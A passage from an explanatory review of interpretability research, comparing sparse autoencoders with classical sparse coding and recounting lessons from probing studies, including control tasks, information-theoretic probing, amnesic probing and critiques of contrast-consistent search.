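The iterative method did no better than the SAE, and the method that clearly did best computes its codes in one pass, as the SAE does. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an encoder can find interpretable features without being simple, which the middle row supports. They say they had not optimised the iterative method for this scale and don't know why the extra layer helped so much.

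More training data may not close the gap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that the gap persisted across different amounts of data, numbers of features and levels of sparsity. The gap also led SAEs to fail when familiar features appeared in new combinations. This could be a problem when using an SAE to spot unusual behaviour, because a warning sign might be a combination that was rare or absent in training.

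### K-SVD on a language model

The scale argument has weakened. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted K-SVD to run on 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Extrapolating from a smaller problem, they estimate that ordinary K-SVD would take over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from this data. Their version took about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 processor threads.

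Most of the speed-up came from reorganising the calculation. Matching pursuit normally recomputes the overlap between every atom and the remainder at each step. The faster version computes the overlaps between all pairs of atoms in advance, so each step needs only a look-up and an addition. Ordinary K-SVD updates atoms one after another, while the faster version updates a batch of atoms in parallel, one per thread, and shares the results before starting the next batch. It also processes the data in batches of 65,536 vectors instead of all at once.

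They tested the dictionaries on six metrics from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. One measures how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activation vectors, and another measures how well one or a few features identify known concepts. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on everything except automated interpretability and one setting of the concept test. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on automated interpretability. The Stanford AI Lab post about the project says that it was competitive on all six metrics, which overstates its result on automated interpretability, probably the metric that interpretability researchers care about most.

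Valentin and colleagues suspect that overlapping atoms caused the weak result. Some of the atoms DB-KSVD learned were almost identical. Learning the atoms in groups, each fitted to what the previous groups had left unexplained, reduced the overlap and improved interpretability with 4,096 atoms. With 16,384 atoms it made little difference to interpretability.

They also compared dictionaries for DINOv2, an image model, and used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both methods, so that only the atoms differed. For the larger version of DINOv2, with 32 active atoms, DB-KSVD explained slightly more of the variance (0.817 against 0.794) and scored about the same on interpretability (0.802 against 0.797). The SAE was better at identifying an image's class from a single feature (93.2% accuracy against 89.3%). This held at every setting, so the SAE's features may isolate individual concepts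 better.

These tests used about 3,000 times less data than Bricken and colleagues did. If running time grew in proportion, their 8 billion vectors would take about 17 days on the same machine, which is slow but possible. Valentin and colleagues also found that reconstruction stopped improving after about 1.3 million vectors, with either 4,096 or 16,384 atoms. But Bricken and colleagues had wanted more data because it made features sharper and easier to interpret, and reconstruction doesn't measure that. Larger dictionaries may also need far more data. Under simplified assumptions, a lower bound that Valentin and colleagues cite grows with the square of the number of atoms, so 32 times as many atoms would need about 1,000 times as many examples. (The Stanford post states this relationship the wrong way round.)

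### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Their MP-SAE learns its atoms by gradient descent, as an SAE does, but replaces the encoder with matching pursuit. It has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE because it uses the same matrix to encode and decode. On images of handwritten digits, it reconstructed the input more accurately than four one-pass SAEs at every level of sparsity they tried. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off.

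Matching pursuit should help most with hierarchies of concepts. An SAE may merge a specific feature with the general one it always accompanies, as in the base64 example. Researchers call this feature absorption. An MP-SAE can instead select the general feature first, subtract it, and find the specific one in what is left. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested this on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those each had three specific concepts under them. The standard ReLU SAE and one TopK variant merged specific concepts with their general ones. A variant designed for hierarchies kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Only the MP-SAE kept the levels apart and preserved those relations, as long as concepts on the same level didn't overlap too much.

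On four image models, the MP-SAE also reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than standard SAEs with a similar number of active features. In CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, standard SAEs mostly learned features that responded to either images or text, while the MP-SAE learned many that responded to both. These results are promising, but nobody knows the correct features of CLIP. The paper says that it did not aim to propose a "superior" SAE, and that the method may be poorly suited to data without a hierarchy.

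### Shrinkage, discovered twice

Statisticians already knew about the shrinkage effect that weakened the 2023 SAEs. It comes from the $-\lambda$ in the solver's formula. Robert Tibshirani described it in 1996, in the paper that introduced the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. In 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey reported the same effect in SAEs and called it "feature suppression", and O'Neill and colleagues point out the connection.

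Two new designs followed that year. Gated SAEs decide which features are active separately from estimating how active they are, so the penalty need not distort the estimates. Orthogonal matching pursuit already did something similar by choosing atoms and then refitting their activities by least squares. JumpReLU SAEs leave any activity above the threshold unchanged. Zhu and colleagues identify this as a version of hard thresholding, a standard tool in signal processing.

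SAE researchers could therefore have learned about the problem and possible remedies from the older literature. But using an L1 penalty in 2023 was not necessarily an oversight. SAEs with this penalty are easy to train, and statisticians still use the lasso despite the shrinkage. The two new designs also appeared within about a year of Bricken and colleagues' paper, so the delay was short.

### Are an SAE's features unique?

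Recent theorems extend some of the classical uniqueness results to SAEs. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a theorem for TopK SAEs. If such an SAE reproduces every activation vector exactly with the required number of active features, its features are unique apart from their order and scale. Chen and colleagues proved a uniqueness result that doesn't require knowing how many features there are. It also covers superposition if the features are sparse and nearly perpendicular. In practice, SAEs don't reach zero error, and the one that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had a normalised error of about 6%.

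Other theorems give conditions under which training finds the true features, and Dorrell summarises two of them. Tang and colleagues (2025) showed that, with enough sparsity, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the training objective. Cui and colleagues (2026) proved recovery for extremely sparse features whose directions have dot products of zero or less. The three vectors in the plane show why that case is easy. Their dot products are all $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the one-pass encoder with $\lambda = 0$ always returns the correct code if only one feature is ever active, but it can fail when two are active together.

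*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) goes further by not assuming that the SAE is perfectly trained or large enough to hold every feature. According to the theory, if the data have a sufficiently efficient sparse description, that description is essentially unique, and even an SAE that is too small will recover some of the description's atoms. The theory predicts that features from a small SAE should reappear in a larger one, and that SAEs trained on different data should share features. Researchers can check both predictions without knowing the true features.

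*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether SAEs learn dictionaries whose codes are unique, and that their encoders are probably too simple to reach the solutions that the classical theorems describe. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an SAE set to use too few active features mixes correlated features together, even if their directions are perpendicular. Perpendicular directions do not overlap at all, so low overlap alone is not enough to prevent the mixing.

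### Could an algorithm be too strong?

Similar benchmark scores don't show whether classical methods or SAEs find truer features. Valentin and colleagues suggest that two different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. But both methods assume that activation vectors are sums of a few directions, so they could make the same errors where that assumption fails. The benchmark may also be too coarse to distinguish them.

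Researchers know the true features in artificial data, so they can test whether a method that reconstructs the data well has also found the correct features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with larger and more realistic datasets than O'Neill and colleagues used. As the features overlapped more, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Standard SAEs did not show this pattern. The more powerful matching pursuit encoder was apparently fitting the overlap between features, so a weaker encoder was an advantage here. This supports what Bricken and colleagues said about overfitting. It also means that sparse coding's clear advantage over the SAE on 16 independent features in 8 dimensions may not carry over to real models.

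They used "too strong" to mean that an algorithm might find real features that the model can't read, which is a different problem from overfitting. Their argument from NP-hardness is not convincing, since matching pursuit and L1 minimisation are both efficient and neither solves the NP-hard problem exactly. But even efficient methods can outperform a neuron. In the three-vector example, the solver correctly finds the second feature in $3d_1 + d_2$, while a neuron in the next layer that reads along $d_2$ receives $-0.5$ and does not activate.

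O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to simple encoders too strict because activation vectors come out of many rounds of attention and neuron layers. That explains how a complicated vector arises, but the worry was about what the model can read from it afterwards. A deep model has more layers in which to extract a feature step by step, whereas in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model the neurons' activations feed almost directly into the output. The worry was therefore more reasonable for the one-layer model than for the deeper models researchers study now.

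To test it, researchers would have to change a feature's activity and see whether the model's output changes as expected. The interpretability scores for GPT-2 only measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. One SAEBench metric is based on changing features and checking the model's answers, and DB-KSVD did reasonably well on it, but it gives a single score for the whole dictionary. A more direct experiment would be to change, one at a time, the features that an iterative method finds and an SAE misses.

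## What did early probing research learn about misleading results?

NLP researchers were training probes on neural networks by 2016. By 2021 they had shown that a probe can score well on an untrained network, on meaningless labels, and on properties that the model does not use, so high accuracy needed more explanation than it had at first seemed to. They had also developed a check for each of these problems, which anyone who trained a probe later could have used.

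### The standard experiment

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, wanted to find out what a sentence vector, a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence, contains. They produced vectors for Wikipedia sentences in several ways and trained small classifiers on them to predict how long a sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. They assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vectors, the vectors do not encode it, or at least not in a useful way.

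Researchers drew equally direct conclusions when a probe succeeded. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, designed ten probing tasks, such as predicting the tense of a sentence's main verb. If the classifier succeeds, they wrote, the network "is storing readable tense information". They made sure that no main verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising a list of past-tense verbs.

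One of the 2016 results shows how decodable information can arise by accident. Adi and colleagues made some of their sentence vectors by averaging word vectors. A classifier put these sentences into the correct one of eight length ranges 45% to 65% of the time, even though averaging should hide the number of words. Always guessing the most common range would have been right 20% of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the classifier was not relying on particular words to predict length.

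A classifier could predict the number of words in a sentence from the average of its word vectors, even though nobody had trained the vectors to represent this. The length of the average vector was probably a main clue. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, so the average gets shorter as the number of words grows. For example, the average of $n$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for 4 words and 0.2 for 25.

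### Untrained networks do surprisingly well

Conneau and colleagues also tried their tasks on networks that had pretrained word vectors but otherwise random weights. One recurrent network predicted tense with 89.2% accuracy before any training and 90.5% after learning to translate English into German. It identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 88.8% accuracy before training and only 56.0% after. They concluded that the network's design must suit sentences even before training.

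Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found a less flattering explanation. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including translation and language modelling, and left others untrained. Their probes then labelled the part of speech of each word in newspaper text. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the first layer of an untrained network and of their largest bidirectional language model:

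| Share of the labelled data used to train the probe | Each word's most common tag | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The trained model beat the untrained network by only 3 points with all the data, but by 20 points with 1% of it. With that 1%, the untrained network did worse than looking up each word's most common tag.

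Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights mix the vectors of neighbouring words in a way that a probe can partly undo. Given enough examples, the probe could then memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation vector. The probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained language models therefore had less information about neighbouring words, but probes still tagged words more accurately from their activations, which suggests that the models had learned some grammar.

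Saphra and Wiegreffe later wrote that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In the tagging results, however, when the probes were trained on all the data, the untrained networks beat every network trained to reproduce its input but none of the translation models or bidirectional language models.

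### Control tasks

Probing an untrained network shows how well a probe can do when the model has learned nothing, but not how much the probe memorises. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring memorisation directly by training the probe on labels that have no linguistic meaning.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" assigns each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. For example, "run" might be tagged "determiner" both in "a long run", where it is really a noun, and in "they run", where it is really a verb. To predict these tags, a probe has to work out which word a vector stands for and remember that word's tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, memorising tags would not help on new text, and the probe would score no better than chance.

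Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose that a test text has 200 words, 190 of which also occur in the training text, and that guessing is right one time in ten. A probe with a perfect memory would get about 191 control labels right, or 95.5%. Now compare two probes:

| Probe | Real tags correct | Control labels correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
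| Large | 194 (97%) | 188 (94%) | 3 points |
| Small | 192 (96%) | 120 (60%) | 36 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached nearly the same score by memorising. The small probe's 96% is better evidence that the vectors themselves separate nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern in ELMo, a recurrent language model that was popular at the time. The table shows their results for parts of speech, in percent:

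| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

ELMo's activation vectors have 1,024 numbers and there are 45 tags, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights. A hidden layer of 1,000 units raises that to more than a million. The extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Smaller hidden layers and less training data helped, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

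ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, the second layer scored 96.6%, below the first layer's 97.2% and barely above the 96.3% of an untrained network. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammar. This is plausible, but it also shows a weakness of the measure, since a layer's selectivity can rise when it loses information about word identities without gaining any about grammar.

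*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The model's vectors contain word identities, which help with the control task, so the score doesn't depend on the probe alone.

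### Measuring a probe's effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label costs

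$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. That is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.15 bits for $p = 0.9$. Bob also needs the probe, so its cost has to count too.

One way to count it is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on it and use them to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. Suppose there are 1,000 labels with four possible values, and the probe ends up giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 on both the real and the control task:

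| Block | Bits for real tags | Bits for control labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels, no probe | 200 | 200 |
| Next 400 labels | 61 ($p = 0.9$) | 695 ($p = 0.3$) |
| Last 500 labels | 76 ($p = 0.9$) | 76 ($p = 0.9$) |
| Total | 337 | 971 |

A probe could reach identical final accuracy on the real and control labels, but the control labels took almost three times as many bits to encode because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

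Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. On the bottom layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). As expected, the real labels had a shorter code (173,000 bits) than the control labels (302,000 bits). Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the control task, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real task.

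They also used a second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. It gave similar results. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers when trained on real tags, but 272 and 260 when trained on the control labels.

Code length and selectivity can still rank layers differently. Voita and Titov needed 96,000 bits to encode the real part-of-speech tags using the first contextual layer and 115,000 using the second, so the tags were easier to extract from the first. Hewitt and Liang had found that probes on the second layer were more selective. The two results are compatible because code length here measures how easy the real task is, while selectivity compares performance on that task with performance on one that requires memorising.

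### Is the information already in the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the distinction between what the vectors encode and what the probe learns. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe gives a lower bound:

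$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average cross-entropy loss in bits per label. With four equally common tags, $H(T)$ is 2 bits. If a linear probe's loss is 0.8 bits, the vectors contain at least 1.2 bits of information about the tag. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.5 bits, they contain at least 1.5 bits. Both lower bounds are correct, but the larger probe's is closer to the full amount. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex.

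A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a word's tag than the sentence does. They don't contain less either, as long as different sentences never produce identical vectors, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers. By this measure, BERT adds nothing to the raw text, an awkward result for probing. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights if it also gives different sentences different vectors, so it helps explain why untrained networks did well.

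The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on treating information as the only thing worth measuring. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original but is harder to read. Most researchers who train probes want to know how easy the model has made it to extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction", and code length is one attempt at it.

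They also proposed comparing BERT's vectors with vectors that represent each word without its context. BERT's vectors gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by 12% at most. Most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so high tagging accuracy is weak evidence that a model understands context.

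### Should probes be simple?

The advice to use the best probe available contradicted a common preference for simple ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, quotes a 2018 paper by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, who warned that a complex probe might infer features that the network itself doesn't use. Control tasks gave a second reason to prefer simple probes, since larger ones memorise more.

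A network might also encode a property in a form that no simple probe can extract. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this when they trained probes to predict which other word each word depends on, as a subject depends on its verb. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, one with two hidden layers reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the simplest type. But before tuning, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control version, so accuracy alone could not justify using a larger probe.

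The right probe size therefore depends on the question. A researcher estimating the total information should use the strongest probe, while one studying how accessible that information is should limit or measure the probe's complexity. Belinkov also describes a compromise by Pimentel, Saphra and others, which is to report accuracy for probes of varying complexity. None of these methods, including linear probes, shows that the model uses the information a probe finds.

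### Removing information to test whether a model uses it

Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that models can encode properties they don't need for their task. As Belinkov explains, the researchers trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

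Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property and checking whether the model got worse. They train a linear probe for the property, then delete the direction that it reads from every activation vector. For the toy probe with weights $w = (1,-1,1)$, the vector for "chats" becomes

$$h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w = (3,1,2) - \tfrac{4}{3}(1,-1,1) = \left(\tfrac{5}{3}, \tfrac{7}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

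After the deletion, every word's vector has a dot product of zero with $w$, so the probe can no longer distinguish plural from singular. Another probe might still detect the same property along a different direction, so researchers train a new probe and delete again until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Researchers have also used this procedure, iterative nullspace projection, to edit models.

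Deleting anything from a vector can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equally many random directions for comparison. They applied both treatments to BERT's final layer, where the intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly (the words were visible to it in this test). The figures are percentages, except for the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
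|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase far more accurately than chance, yet deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Deleting part-of-speech information caused a large drop. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in performance. Six properties is a small sample, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a model need not use the information a probe can decode.

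The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so the procedure deleted nearly everything, and random deletion did almost as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. This fully restored performance for parts of speech, which suggests that losing that property had caused the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other useful information too.

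The phrase result doesn't prove that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, either. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, deleting phrase boundaries reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The method also removes only what linear probes can find.

Other experiments have found that models do use the information that a probe detects. Belinkov describes a 2018 study by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activation vectors. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement.

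### Which check answers which doubt?

Belinkov does not ask every study to run every check. He recommends choosing them according to the claim, and the research he reviews supports roughly these pairings:

| Doubt | Check |
|---|---|
| Is the accuracy high for this task? | Compare it with guessing the most common label, and with human accuracy or the best known system |
| Did the model learn the property in training? | Train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights |
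| Does the property depend on context? | Train the probe on word vectors without context |
| Did the probe memorise words? | Run a control task |
| Is the property easy to extract? | Measure code length, or compare probes of different sizes |
| Did the model's task require the property? | Train the model on data where the property never varies |
| Does the model use the property? | Remove or change it and observe the output |

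Control tasks work best for properties of single words, and Belinkov found it less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted them to other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies models that reason step by step, assigns random labels to positions in the reasoning instead of to words, because position was the shortcut a probe might use.

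Some doubts remain even if a probe passes all these tests. The labelled sentences may be a poor sample of the property they are meant to represent, and a result about one trained model may not hold for another with the same design. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since a different probe or more data might have succeeded. And a probe can only test for properties chosen in advance, as Yun and colleagues argued.

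## Did later interpretability work repeat the mistakes that probing had exposed?

Some later work repeated these mistakes. A 2022 paper introduced a well-known method for finding what a model "knows" but cited none of the standard work on probing, and other researchers soon showed that the method could pick up features unrelated to truth. Research on a model trained on the board game Othello avoided the main mistakes by comparing against untrained networks and by changing activation vectors to see the effect. The record on SAEs is mixed. Bricken and colleagues tested their method on an untrained one-layer model in 2023, but a 2025 study of larger models found that popular scores could be almost as high on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

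### Searching for truth without labels

A language model may output a falsehood even though its activation vectors contain the right answer, for instance because it is imitating a common misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find that answer without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

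1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activation vector at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true.

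The probe never sees the right answers. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises uncertain predictions. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. The loss reaches zero only if one text gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0.

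CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across ten datasets and five models. Choosing the answer the model rated more probable, after correcting for its bias towards one answer, scored 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers scored 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, placing a series of absurd answers before the question lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS still scored 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a consistency that few other features in a model are likely to share.

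Stephen Casper, in his 2023 post on blind spots in safety research, objected that CCS was a form of contrastive probing. He wrote that the CCS paper used the word "probe" but did not engage with the probing literature, although others had already trained probes without labels. He also thought "self-supervised" was a better description than "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of true and false statements. He called these points nitpicks, but the paper's reference list does omit Hewitt and Liang's paper on control tasks, Belinkov's review, and an influential 2016 paper on linear probes by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. One of the four authors, Dan Klein, is a prominent NLP researcher, so the divide between the two communities doesn't fully explain the omissions.

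The paper's main comparisons also left out a probe with random weights, which matters more than usual for CCS. The loss does not determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. A random direction that gets 35% of answers right therefore counts as 65% accurate, so 50% is too low a baseline. Later studies added the random probe, including *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which compares it with six probing methods.

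### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

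This probe has the best possible loss, and its answers depend only on the number of letters. A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. For a slightly corrected version of the loss, anyone can turn a probe into one that predicts any chosen property without changing the loss, by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts wherever the old and new predictions disagree.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to represent them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested what CCS finds in practice. In the first experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Two simpler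 methods, principal component analysis and clustering, learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. So did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

A more realistic version randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the text repeated the opinion several times. In a third experiment, on sorting texts by topic, Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question, but examples in the prompt showed that she answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies, while the simpler methods were mostly accurate. Probes trained on the right answers worked well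 in all the experiments.

A standard control task could not have revealed this problem, because it trains a probe on random labels and CCS takes no labels. The banana experiment gets round this by writing the random labels into the text. Farquhar and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio but not Hewitt and Liang, so they probably came up with the idea independently.

It is surprising that a linear probe could find a word like "banana", which appears in both the version of a review labelled "positive" and the one labelled "negative". If the word only added a fixed vector to the activations, it would shift both versions equally, and a linear probe could not give them opposite answers. The model must therefore represent some combination of the label and the word. With Alice, that combination could be whether the label agrees with her opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may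 only be detecting that the same word occurs twice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

The distractions were artificial, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that nothing as drastic as "Banana" is likely to occur in a real dataset. Collin Burns had anticipated part of the objection in 2022, when he suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what many different people and groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet. The disagreement remains open because nobody has counted these features.

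In Burns and colleagues' own tests, a simpler method that ignored consistency reached 70.1% accuracy. It used the direction in which the differences between the paired vectors vary most. The CCS loss therefore added about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a prominent feature, while Scott Emmons concluded in 2023 that most of the accuracy came from the contrast pairs. Both can be right, since truth may well be the most prominent difference in simple datasets but not in others. Step 3 of CCS removes the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent need not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from this problem.

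The accuracy figures for CCS are still valid, but the explanation of why it works is not. Reading the probing literature would probably have led Burns and colleagues to include a random baseline and to be more careful about what the probe had found. They would not have found the theorem there, because it concerns a loss that earlier probes did not use.

### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict where places are and when things happened. They put names through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

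$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2.$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation vector for one name, and the matching row of $Y$ is its latitude and longitude, or its date. The penalty limits overfitting, which is a danger when a probe has thousands of weights per coordinate. Its strength $\lambda$ was chosen by predicting the coordinates or date of each name in the training set with a probe fitted to all the others. The probes found linear representations of both space and time.

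Unlike Burns and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark cite Alain and Bengio as well as Belinkov's review, which explains control tasks. The kind of memorising that control tasks measure is also much less of a concern in their design. Hewitt and Liang's probes saw the same words in training and testing, so remembering a word's label helped. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, each name contributes one vector per layer, so remembering the coordinates of Paris does not help a probe locate Lyon.

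A probe might still use other shortcuts, such as detecting only that Lyon is in France and placing it near the centre of the country, which would look accurate on a world map. The most informative scores are therefore those for regions excluded from the probe's training data.

The idea that text contains a map is also older than language models of this kind. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the locations of American cities from how often their names occurred together in text. Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries and cities from word vectors in 2015, and Barez and colleagues list their study among the papers that popularised probing. A small example shows how little is needed. Suppose that a collection of newspapers mentions three cities together this often:

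| | with Boston | with New York | with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| New York | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Washington | 2 | 8 | 10 |

If we treat each row as a word vector, a probe with weights $(1, 0, -1)$ scores Boston 8, New York 0 and Washington $-8$, which orders the cities from north to south. Yet nobody would say that this table understands geography. A probe trained on word vectors is therefore a useful baseline for Llama 2, because only the improvement over it can show what the larger model adds.

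Even a large improvement would not show whether the model uses its map. Two months later, *More than Correlation* (2023) changed spatial representations in other language models to test whether those models used them, and found that the changes affected the models' predictions.

### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input contained only lists of moves, never the state of the board. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activation vectors.

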